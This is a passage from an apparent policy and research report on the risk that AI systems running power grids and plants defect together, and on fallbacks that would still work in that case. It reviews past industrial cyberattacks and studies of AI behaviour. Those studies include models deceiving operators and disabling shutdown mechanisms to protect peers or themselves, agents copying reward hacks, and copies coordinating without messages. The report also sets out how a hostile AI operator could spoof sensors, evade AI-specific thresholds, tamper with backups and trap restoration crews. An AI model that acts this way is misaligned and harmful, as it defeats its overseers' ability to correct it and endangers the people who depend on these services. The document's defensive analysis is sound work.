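A shared model is therefore a kind of hub that does not appear on the grid's wiring diagram. Replacing a few large power stations with thousands of small ones removes physical hubs, but this hub remains if the small stations share a controller. Attackers have already exploited shared equipment at dispersed generating sites in Poland. Islanding is vulnerable in the same way, because a hostile controller could hide the disturbance, keep the breakers closed or leave the island unbalanced. Simple relays that act at a fixed frequency would still separate the grid if AI systems cannot change their settings, but the relays could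 not make a power station run.

Keeping the islands apart all the time would also prevent them from sharing reserves. In their earlier study, Salmeron and colleagues joined two copies of the test grid with three lines and doubled the attackers' budget. In one comparison, the pair lost 70% of its demand, compared with 81% for the single grid. With very small budgets, the pair did worse because the attackers could concentrate on weak points in one half. A grid that normally runs connected but can separate when needed gets most of the benefits of both connection and separation.

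Islanding can still reduce the harm from defection. AI agents can pick up behaviour from one another, so cutting the links between islands could keep a problem that starts in one from spreading to the others. It also makes a joint defection harder to time, because a controller that cannot communicate has less evidence that others will join it. But any crisis bad enough to split the grid is visible in every island and could itself serve as the signal to defect.

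The clearest benefit is a place from which to recover. If people, or controllers with no connection to the shared model, run one of the ten islands, and that island has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten falls from 1% to 0.01%. Operators could then rebuild outwards from the surviving island, as they did in Spain. Unlike in Spain, though, they would first have to remove the hostile controllers from each neighbouring area and run its equipment some other way.

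## Cyberattacks that targeted safety systems and recovery

Human attackers have already done much of what a hostile controller could do from inside a plant, including showing operators false readings, disabling protective equipment and obstructing repairs. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, found that nearly all attacks on industrial processes affect protection or safety to some degree. In the five cases below, investigators could identify which assumption failed and what limited the damage. All the attackers were outsiders who had to break in first, unlike an AI system that already runs a plant.

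### Stuxnet

Operators can respond to a fault only if their instruments reveal it. Stuxnet, American and Israeli malware, exploited this at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. An early version attacked the digital system that protected linked groups of centrifuges from dangerous pressure. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* explains that the software recorded the plant's normal readings, replayed them during an attack, and blocked operators from changing the valve settings. The recording lasted 21 seconds and ran in a loop.

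A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It also shut off the warnings and safety controls, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) concludes that nobody would have discovered the early version without this cruder successor.

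The plant's defences worked only if its controllers passed on what their sensors measured. The alarm software received the same false values as the operators' screens, so it gave no independent check. More screens or operators would not have helped, but a pressure gauge with its own wiring might have.

Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but the plant could absorb such losses. Up to 10% of its centrifuges broke each year in normal use, so the designers had made them quick to replace. The same institute's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that production of enriched uranium rose significantly in the winter of 2009–10, although it stayed far below the machines' designed capacity. Redundancy meant for accidents therefore also helped against sabotage. But frequent breakdowns probably also make sabotage harder to recognise.

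### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The attacks began within 30 minutes of one another, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert that the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with Ukrainian staff. The companies believed that the attackers had obtained valid login details beforehand. The attackers then opened the circuit breakers remotely, using the same kinds of tools as the companies' own engineers.

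The attackers also targeted systems that would help the companies recover. They scheduled the backup power for some servers to disconnect and erased operators' computers. They also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had regained their computers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) likens the loss of these links to "blowing the bridges". The attackers also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

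The companies' recovery arrangements relied on the main supply and its backups not failing together, but the attackers made both fail by attacking them at once.

Vendor diversity didn't stop the attackers either. Each of the three companies ran its grid with software from a different vendor. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the attackers had exploited a flaw in any of the products. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, which gave them time to learn each system and operate it as its owner would. The differences in software probably made the attack more work, but all three companies still lost control at almost the same time.

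Crews limited the damage by working the equipment by hand, restoring power within about six hours. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached only a small share of the country's customers. Repairing the control systems took much longer. According to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), some locations lacked automated control for a year or more.

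CISA advised operators to prepare contingency plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Planning for coordinated AI defection would require a similar assumption, though CISA had human intruders in mind.

### Ukraine, 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers opened every circuit breaker at a transmission substation north of Kyiv. Software issued the commands, whereas in an attack a year earlier people had operated the breakers remotely. The software supported several standard grid communication protocols, so it did not depend on one vendor's products. Operators restored power in about an hour, and the attack looked like a smaller repeat of the previous year's.

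Slowik later reached a different view after studying the software again alongside network logs from the grid company. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) describes the sequence Slowik reconstructed. The attackers first caused the blackout. An hour later, they disabled the substation's computers, so staff could no longer monitor its digital systems. After that, they tried to disable four protective relays, which automatically open a breaker when the current becomes dangerous.

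Attacking the relays after the blackout, when no power was flowing, would have made little sense if the blackout was the attackers' only aim. Slowik inferred that they expected engineers to rush to restore power by hand. Without working relays, a surge could then have damaged a transformer or a line and caused an outage of weeks or months. Sergio Caltagirone, also of Dragos, told Greenberg that the victim's response is what ultimately causes the harm.

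The relays were the protective layer, and the operators assumed that equipment protected before a blackout would still be protected after it. The attack on the relays failed because the attackers sent their commands to the wrong addresses. The operators may also have restored power before that attack began.

The evidence for the attackers' intention is indirect, since it comes from the software and the order of events. Even a successful attack on the relays might not have damaged anything, because the substation may have had backup relays. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* notes that Slowik himself allowed for other safeguards. The attackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. Still, the attempt on the relays is well established, and it shows that attackers can plan around the operators'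 response.

### Triton, 2017

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that shuts down the process if the process leaves safe limits. This system is meant to work even if the ordinary controls fail. In 2017 attackers placed software known as Triton or Trisis in the safety system of a Saudi oil refinery. The software could replace the instructions that determine when the controller acts.

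Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes the controller as triple-redundant, with three processors that run the same instructions and vote on every output. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This two-out-of-three vote is a good defence against a random error in one processor, but it depends on the instructions being sound. If an attacker gives all three processors the same bad instructions, their outputs match and the vote passes. Comparing the processors can still expose a botched change that leaves them different.

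Two other barriers should have kept the attackers out. One was separation between the safety system and the rest of the plant's network. Many operators give this up because a shared network is cheaper and makes the safety system's data easier to use. The other was a physical key switch on the controller that prevents anyone from changing its instructions when set to "run", but someone had left it on "program" while the plant was operating.

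The refinery shut down, with no explosion or gas leak. Dragos pointed out that breaching a safety system does not necessarily make the plant unsafe, as long as the system fails safe, meaning that a fault leads to a shutdown. Causing physical damage is much harder than causing a shutdown. The attackers would need to know where removing the automatic protection would lead to disaster, with no relief valve or other safeguard to prevent it. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this just by spying on a network. Each safety system is also tailored to its plant, so the attackers could not easily have repeated the attack elsewhere.

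### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. A grid with many small generating sites should be hard to attack because losing any one of them matters little, but these attackers hit many on the same day. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, attributes all these attacks to the same group.

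The farms were scattered across the country, but their equipment and settings were much alike:

| Equipment | How widely the sites shared it | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall with remote access | One make at every affected site | Reachable from the internet, with no second login check |
| Controllers linking the site to the grid operator | One make at most sites, a second make at others | Factory-set logins |
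| Converters for communication lines | One make at every affected site | Factory-set logins |
| On-site operator computers | One make of software at some sites | A default password set at installation |

Reused passwords may also have made the break-ins easier. CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got in, because they had erased the firewalls' records. But it reports that the industry commonly uses the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password can give access to several.

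The exceptions support this explanation. Where an operator computer had a different password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. A small difference in settings protected those machines, even though they ran the same software as the ones the attackers destroyed.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. With the access they had, the attackers might also have been able to stop generation, but according to CERT Polska, losing all 30 sites would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had gained administrator rights and tried to destroy the data on its computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and halted the destruction on more than 100 machines. A modified version of the attackers' program failed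 the same day.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers also reached a second heat and power plant, which supplied heat to 50,000 residents. They got in from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with both sites. The network's settings let any connected device contact any other, and the plant's device still had its factory login. Its owners had in effect treated the network as safe because it was private. The network was a hidden hub connecting the sites, and a shared AI model would be a similar hub for the systems that use it.

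At this second plant, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and locked the controllers with a password. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their instructions from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers remained in the network for more than two hours after the operators began restoring the controllers.

Maintenance was under way at the plant, so staff at first thought a contractor had caused the shutdown by mistake, and they reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of other attacks that day, but it needed more than three months to reconstruct the incident. The resets that quickly restored the plant had also deleted records from the controllers. An adversarial failure can therefore look like an independent one at each site, and people may recognise the pattern only when somebody compares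 the sites.

### Which limits would bind an AI operator

Several of these attacks fell short because the attackers lacked knowledge. Those in Ukraine in 2016 used wrong addresses, and those in Poland could not guess the unusual passwords. An AI system that runs a substation would already have the addresses and logins it needs for its work. SANS and E-ISAC point out that a long campaign gives defenders many chances to notice intruders. An AI operator would need less of the preparation that can expose outsiders, because studying the plant and sending it commands would be part of its normal job.

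The need for local knowledge has also limited how many plants an attacker can damage at once. Stuxnet was specific to Natanz, and Triton would have needed extensive new work for each plant. If AI systems ran 100 plants, each instance could learn its own plant through ordinary work, and all 100 could prepare in parallel. This is probably the most important difference between these cases and coordinated defection. The AI systems could still fail, however. SANS and E-ISAC think the 2015 attackers tested their methods on their own equipment beforehand, but an AI operator might have no safe place to rehearse, and rare combinations of commands could have effects it did not expect.

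Passwords and firewalls would still limit an AI system to the equipment it has permission to use. SANS and E-ISAC suggest dividing that permission further, for instance by letting one workstation control only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones. An intruder at one workstation could then reach only half of the breakers. This division would protect less against defection if instances of the same model ran both workstations.

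Fail-safe equipment works whatever the attacker's intention, if the AI system can't alter it. For example, no software can turn the key switch at the Saudi refinery, so the switch would stop an AI operator as well as a human intruder if people kept the key and returned the switch to "run" after every change. That would take discipline, because an AI system that maintained the safety instructions would have legitimate reasons to ask for access, and staff might find it convenient to leave the switch in "program".

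But failing safe protects people and machinery without keeping the supply running. Dragos considered a plant shutdown the easiest result to achieve by tampering with a safety system. For one refinery, that means lost production. If AI operators caused 50 power stations to trip at once, the country would lose power, even though every station might be undamaged. Security software like that at the large Polish plant could stop some attacks earlier, since it worked there even against intruders with administrator rights. However, an AI system that managed the software could switch it off.

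Operators in Ukraine restored the power supply manually in 2015, and operators at the second Polish plant recovered it without its disabled controllers. Neither group had to identify or defeat the attackers first. Both recoveries depended on staff who understood the plant and on equipment that people could still operate, and the Polish recovery also required clean backups. If an AI system had maintained those backups, it could have altered them in advance. An AI operator would also know the restoration procedure, so it could more easily set a trap like the one Slowik described.

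The surrounding grid also kept working in all three grid attacks. Ukraine's distribution crews reconnected customers to a transmission system that still had power, and Poland had enough other generation to do without the affected farms. A much wider attack would not necessarily overwhelm the crews, because each region has its own crews. But they could not restore power to customers if the power stations and transmission lines feeding their region were also under hostile control.

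## Fallback requirements and what they take for granted

The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 used a fallback, the last of the four ordinary defences. Regulators require fallbacks for many essential services. Using a fallback takes five steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Notice the failure | The failure is visible |
| Decide to switch | The failed system does not control the switch |
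| Transfer control | The fallback has no shared cause of failure with the normal system |
| Run in reduced mode | Outside help is available |
| Restore normal working | The restored software can be trusted |

Most accidents satisfy all five assumptions. If a control room burns down, its staff know at once, the fire can't stop them from moving to another building, and the software they reinstall later is the same as before. An AI system that turned against its operators could try to make any of them false.

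### Noticing the failure and deciding to switch

North American grid operators must have a plan for losing their main control centre. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008) allows them at most two hours to bring the backup fully into use, and requires the plan to establish who has authority to order the switch to the backup. The standard is meant to keep the grid reliable when a control centre "becomes inoperable". A centre whose AI system shows normal readings while preparing an attack would still look operable, so nobody would have a reason to order the switch.

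Guidance written specifically for AI has a similar gap. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance issued jointly by nine agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Such thresholds suit a model that becomes less accurate as conditions change, but a system planning to defect could stay above all of them until it acted.

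In the same advice, CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, separate temperature or vibration sensors, and their own senses. This would work better against deception, but like a separately wired pressure gauge at Natanz, these checks help only if the AI system cannot alter them.

Staff who notice something wrong must still decide to switch to a backup. Running on one is inconvenient and sometimes risky, so they want to be sure the problem is real. An AI system could exploit this by causing a few false alarms beforehand or by advising that a sensor is faulty. The decision is also harder when the trouble comes from outside the plant. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) considers emergency managers who suspect an AI agent in a data centre of disrupting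 local infrastructure. Many customers share such a centre, so without preparation the managers might be unable to work out in time what to shut down.

The joint guidance calls for failsafes that return AI-run processes to traditional automation or manual control, and it advises operators to keep control over when AI features in purchased equipment are on or off. It leaves the design of the failsafe to the operator, so a button in the control software and a physical switch that cuts off the AI system's commands would both qualify. Only the physical switch would work against an AI system that controls the software.

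### When the backup shares the cause

EOP-008 requires that the main and backup control centres do not depend on each other to function, and that a process keeps the backup consistent with the main centre. These requirements work well together for accidents. Operators who move to the backup after a fire need familiar tools and current data, and the backup needs its own power and communications.

For AI systems, the two requirements can conflict. The easiest way to keep two centres consistent is to run the same model in both and update them together. Each centre could still work if the other burned down, so the pair would plausibly meet the independence requirement. But if the model had a hostile disposition, both centres would have it. The standard separates the centres' functions but does not require their software to come from different sources.

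NERC waives the backup requirement during an unplanned outage of the primary or backup centre, expressly to avoid requiring a third. An operator that expects to be without one of the two for more than six months has six months to submit a plan for replacing it. These rules are reasonable if a second failure during the repair would be a coincidence, but much less so if whatever disabled the first centre is also trying to disable the second.

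Operators cannot remove a shared cause that they don't know about. The joint AI guidance therefore recommends making an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and asking suppliers how they have built AI into their products and where the models run. Such an inventory could reveal that the control room, its backup and the maintenance contractor all use one model. Finding this out costs little compared with replacing any of the three.

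### Borrowed crews

A fallback usually needs more people than normal operation does. Electricity companies therefore lend each other crews after storms, which is cheaper than each employing enough staff for its own worst week.

Suppose that 100 utilities share a pool of emergency crews, and each has a 1% chance of needing them in a given week. If the calls are independent, the probability that exactly k utilities call is

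C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities from 100. Adding the probabilities for zero to five calls gives 99.95%. A pool that can serve five utilities at once is therefore enough in all but about one week in 1,900, or one week in 36 years.

If 60 utilities call in the same week, the pool can help only five and the other 55 have to wait. If each job takes a week, the last one finishes after 12 weeks. The formula gives 60 simultaneous calls a probability of about 10⁻⁹², so a planner who relied on it would never prepare for them. The formula would also make a small expansion look very worthwhile, because adding enough crews for a sixth utility would reduce shortages to about one week in 270 years. With 60 calls, the same expansion would only shorten the queue from 12 weeks to ten.

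Storms already cause many utilities to call for help at once, but they cover a limited area, and utilities outside it can send crews. A shared AI model need not be confined to one region. The 40 utilities that had not called might run the same model, and they would probably keep their crews at home in case they were next. Crews on the road also need fuel, directions and somewhere to sleep, and hostile systems might disrupt all of these. An adversary could also send false requests first, so that the crews were far away when the real requests came.

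### Restoring the grid and its software

Grid operators also need a plan for restarting the grid after a complete shutdown. Under NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, or EOP-005, the plan must identify the black-start power stations and the routes they will use to send power to start others. Each of these stations must be tested at least every three years. Operators must verify the plan at least every five years, using simulations, tests or analysis of real events. Field staff with unusual switching tasks in the plan must get at least two hours of training every two years.

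The main and backup control rooms must each have a copy of the plan, but the copies can be electronic. An AI system with permission to edit the file could change a route or a voltage limit. If the same system also ran the simulations, it could make the altered plan appear to work. A test of a real power station is harder to fake, but it covers only the first stage of a restart.

Restoration can fail from a shared cause even without an adversary. *EOP-005*, a page on the standard from the trade publication RTO Insider, mentions an official report on the risk that natural gas disruptions pose to restoration plans. A gas-fired station cannot restart the grid without gas, and some of the equipment that delivers gas needs electricity.

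After a coordinated defection, operators would also have to restore the software. Jackson points out that an AI-caused power cut might look like storm damage to the public but need a very different repair. Crews might have to shut down the AI system responsible and remove "information debris" from the power company's management systems, rather than clear fallen trees. Jackson's paper is mainly about accidents and sets the most extreme scenarios aside, but an adversary would make this part of the problem worse because it could leave some of the debris on purpose.

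The joint guidance recommends that operators establish a known good state, so they can tell when to restore a system from backup. An operator hit by a hostile AI system would have to decide how far back the last good state was. If the AI system altered the backups 18 months before it defected, an operator that keeps one year of backups has no clean copy. Routine checks might not reveal this, because an altered backup can be complete and load normally. A separate NERC standard, CIP-009, covers recovery plans for the grid's computer systems, and its next version becomes enforceable in July 2028, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*.

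### Nuclear fallbacks before and after 2001

US nuclear regulation provides the main precedent for a fallback written with deliberate attack in mind, although it began by addressing accidents. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its fuel still needs cooling. Many of the cooling pumps run on alternating current from the grid or, if that fails, from emergency diesel generators. Losing both supplies is called a station blackout. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.63, that requires each plant to withstand a station blackout for a specified time and then recover.

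The specified time depends on the number of emergency generators, their reliability, how often the site is likely to lose grid power, and how long restoring it would probably take. For many plants, it came to four or eight hours. A plant may count on an extra power source only if that source has minimal potential to fail from the same cause as the grid or the emergency generators. But the calculation relies on statistics for the length of a power cut, and an adversary that could keep the grid down for three days would defeat an eight-hour plan without attacking the plant itself.

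After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas of a site to explosions or fire, including from an aircraft crash. The requirement was item B.5.b of a February 2002 order and is now part of the rule 10 CFR 50.155. Plants must have ways to maintain or restore reactor core cooling, spent fuel cooling and the integrity of the containment building in those conditions. The requirement extends beyond the attacks in the nuclear design basis threat.

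B.5.b planners started from the damage and asked what staff could still do if part of the site was gone, possibly including the control room and everyone in it. They did not need to estimate how likely an attack was or explain how it would succeed. In response, plants bought portable pumps, kept them away from the main buildings, and wrote instructions for running steam-driven pumps by hand without electricity.

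In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled nearly all its emergency generators. An NRC task force then recommended adding enough B.5.b equipment to deal with several reactors at once and protecting it from floods and earthquakes, which equipment meant for an attack would not necessarily survive. The US industry responded with FLEX, a programme of portable pumps, generators, cables and hoses. Sites generally keep one more set of the main equipment than they have reactors, and can call on two national depots, in Tennessee and Arizona. Each depot initially held five sets, four of them ready to send.

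FLEX thus relies on the same assumption as the shared repair crews, that only a few sites will need help at once. Eight sets are plenty for a disaster at one or two sites, but the United States has more than 50 nuclear sites. The on-site equipment matters more in a nationwide emergency because it does not depend on how many other sites need help.

B.5.b is an imperfect model for coordinated defection, because a crashed aircraft does not interfere with the repairs. The nuclear measures also protect the fuel and do not keep electricity flowing to customers. But starting from the damage suits an adversary whose plans nobody knows. A grid operator could treat every AI-controlled function in its region as lost and hostile, then list what its staff could still do. (The details of the nuclear rules may not last, because a presidential order in May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations.)

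### Changes aimed at an adversary

The most direct protection is an interlock that nobody can reprogram. An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless conditions are safe, such as a mechanical catch or a hard-wired relay that stops a breaker from closing onto an unsynchronised line. Like the key switch at the Saudi refinery, a device without software is out of an AI system's reach. However, such interlocks are inflexible. If two engineers need half a day at each of 500 substations to change a setting, the change takes 500 person-days, compared with perhaps a few minutes by remote control. A fixed device may also block an unusual action that operators need in an emergency.

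Offline copies, including printed restoration plans and software on storage disconnected from every network, protect the last step. Operators need several generations of the software, including some from before the AI system had access to it. Older copies are less likely to contain tampering but more likely to lack recent security fixes and equipment settings. Engineers would have to update them without help from the suspect system and would need clean computers to load them from.

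Drills could test several assumptions together. EOP-008 requires an operator to run its backup for at least two continuous hours once a year, but the operator can do this while its telephones, neighbours and suppliers all work normally. A drill for the adversarial case would take away both control centres and all outside help at once, and give staff some false readings. It would take many more working hours, and any drill that operates real equipment carries a small risk of causing a real power cut. AI systems should not schedule or record such drills, because they would learn the fallback plan in detail.

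Funding enough shared crews for every utility to call at once would be wasteful. A pool that could serve 60 utilities at once would need 12 times the capacity of one that could serve five, and nearly all of it would stand idle in an ordinary week. It would be cheaper for each utility to keep enough people and equipment to supply hospitals, water pumps and other essential users on its own for some weeks. Most customers would still wait for power, but the wait would be less dangerous.

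Even limited measures can be expensive. The US nuclear industry put its spending on safety after Fukushima at about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million per reactor. Most grid sites would need far less, but there are many more of them. Jackson recommends keeping the ability to rebuild infrastructure without AI in case AI becomes untrustworthy, and accepts that maintaining it alongside automation has real costs. Companies may also hesitate to pay because a less careful neighbour could still bring them down, which is a good reason to legally require such fallbacks for everyone.

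The grid rules are not yet moving in that direction. The US energy regulator, FERC, has approved EOP-005-3 and EOP-008-2, which were still current in August 2026. Neither is among the open projects in NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft published that month. However, NERC expects AI tools to be one of its main subjects over the next three years, and this would be a natural opportunity to require fallbacks that work without AI and against it.

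## Why AI systems might defect together

Fallbacks that work when AI systems are hostile, as well as when they are unavailable, are expensive, and they are much less useful if AI systems are unlikely to turn on their operators at the same time. Many employees would normally have to conspire to betray a company on the same day, and there is a good chance that one of them would reveal the plan. AI systems might defect together without conspiring, because they could react alike as copies, guess what the others will do, pick up bad behaviour from one another, or side with other AI systems against people. Researchers have some evidence for each of these, most of it from experiments with little at stake.

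### Copies that react alike

Instances of a model share the same weights, so two that receive the same input calculate essentially the same probabilities for each possible next word. They can still give different answers because the software usually picks each word at random according to those probabilities.

To measure how often copies agree anyway, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put 12 open-ended questions to 16 models, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Each model answered each question 50 times, with no memory of its other answers. The researchers also put the questions to people, 301 of whom took part in the whole study. Their measure was the agreement rate, the probability that two independent respondents give the same answer. If the respondents give answer r with probabilities p(r) and q(r), the agreement rate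 is

Σ p(r) q(r),

added up over all possible answers. For example, a model that names Paris 70% of the time and scatters its other answers over many cities agrees with a copy of itself about half the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

When the only instruction was to give a valid answer, two copies of a model agreed 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for two people. The rate for models ranged from 27% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Google's Gemma 3. The prompt in this version didn't mention another respondent, so the agreement didn't come from attempts to match.

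The risk of joint defection depends largely on how strongly the weights link a cue to an action. Suppose 1,000 instances of a model encounter the same crisis and each defects with probability 0.9. About 900 of them defect, give or take 20, so the randomness hardly matters. If the probability is 0.01, only about ten defect, and operators would probably have time to withdraw the model.

In practice, instances of a model behave less alike because their inputs differ. One runs a dam and another a payroll, and each has its own instructions and history. A cue that reached all of them would have to be public, such as a date, a war or a large blackout. However, different models may also react similarly, because models from different developers often make the same errors, and training on another model's outputs can pass on hidden traits.

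### Matching without messages

Systems that want to act together can also try to predict one another. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who cannot communicate can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. Ballestero and colleagues tested whether AI models can do the same. They repeated their questions with a new goal, which was either to match an unseen respondent or to differ from one. The agreement rates were:

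| Goal | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the other respondent | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the other respondent | 27% | 9% | 3.5% |

Copies matched more than twice as often as people. Even two different models matched more often than two people, and the goal of matching raised their agreement from 37% to 53%. Shared weights cannot explain that increase. The models were looking for the answer that stood out, as they often explained in their written reasoning. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they could name any positive number and 78.8% when they had to match. Describing the other respondent as an identical copy rather than as a person made little difference on average.

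In a large group, many members can act together even if some pairs disagree. The most popular answer has a share at least as large as the rate at which pairs agree, because the sum of the squared shares cannot exceed the largest share. An agreement rate of 72% therefore means that, on average, at least 72% of a model's copies chose the same answer. If 1,000 copies were as good at agreeing on a day to act, more than 700 would choose the same day without exchanging a message. This assumption is doubtful, because choosing when to defect is much harder than naming a colour, and each copy would know little about what the others could see.

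Copies were much worse than people at choosing different answers from one another. Gemma 3 gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when the goal was to differ. Two copies that reason in the same way tend to settle on the same answer, even an obscure one. Picking at random among n answers would reduce matches to 1 in n, but language models are poor at picking at random. This could hamper an attack that needs a division of labour. For example, if ten instances had to attack ten different targets, they could all choose the most obvious one.

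However, operators should not rely on this weakness. Models that reason step by step were better at differing, and two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, collided only 11–12% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Instances at different power stations can also easily divide the work, because each can attack its own station. Adding randomness to the models' answers lowered agreement, but even at extreme settings copies matched more often than people did.

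The games measured an ability, not a motive, as the models tried to match only because their instructions gave them that goal.

### Misconduct that spreads

AI systems that can see one another's work may copy it, including the bad parts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test instead of failing it or reporting it.

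Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of their code, in which an automatic check marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

However, 33% of team agents had already cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that only explained that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

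Vaid's main explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. That would make the cheating less like a mutiny, because the agents were doing what they thought the system would approve. But permission cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats, 59 cheated anyway. Seeing a cheat, even a failed one, also shows an agent how to do it.

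To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid also planted honest agents. When they stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but when they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%.

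The cheating did not last when the circumstances changed. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents who had not). But when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Misconduct that depends on recent examples would be a poor basis for a defection planned years ahead, though it could turn a small defection into a large one during a crisis.

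The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid's experiments used only programming exercises, and nobody has shown that an agent that copies a shortcut would also copy an attack on a power station.

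### Protecting other AI systems

An AI system might also take another's side against people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models routine work that would lead to another model's shutdown if they did it properly. For example, a model might have to grade a second model whose answers were bad enough for the company to retire it. The instructions never mentioned protecting the second model and only let the first find out that the two had worked together before. All eight models tested, from American and Chinese developers, sometimes protected the other model by misleading people or disobeying instructions.

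*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro saved the other model's weights from deletion in up to 97% of trials. Models also protected uncooperative models, but less often. They protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of such trials, compared with 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Operators can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a false report.

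Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know why the models did this. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the researchers suggested either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters for infrastructure because a system with a general aversion to harm should also be reluctant to cut off a hospital's power, whereas solidarity among AI systems would not protect people in this way.

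*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, points towards the more general aversion. It tested four models with the AI colleague replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that falsifies a report to save a colleague, human or AI, is deceiving its operator.

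The replication also retested five of the original models. In most scenarios, it confirmed that the models protected colleagues more when the past relationship was better, but the rates were less stable. Results for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the 99.7% figure, differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again, possibly because Google had changed the model. The evidence that a better relationship increases protection is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it does.

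Another possible objection is that the wording of the prompts caused the behavior. Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without that emphasis, the resistance almost disappeared. Song said the new experiments contained no such language, so the objection does not apply directly. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently protected other models in software that companies use to build agents, although the situations were still invented.

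The most immediate danger is to supervision. If a grid company has one AI system check another, the checker can help a defection without joining it, just by leaving a worrying sign out of its report.

### A joint attack outside the laboratory

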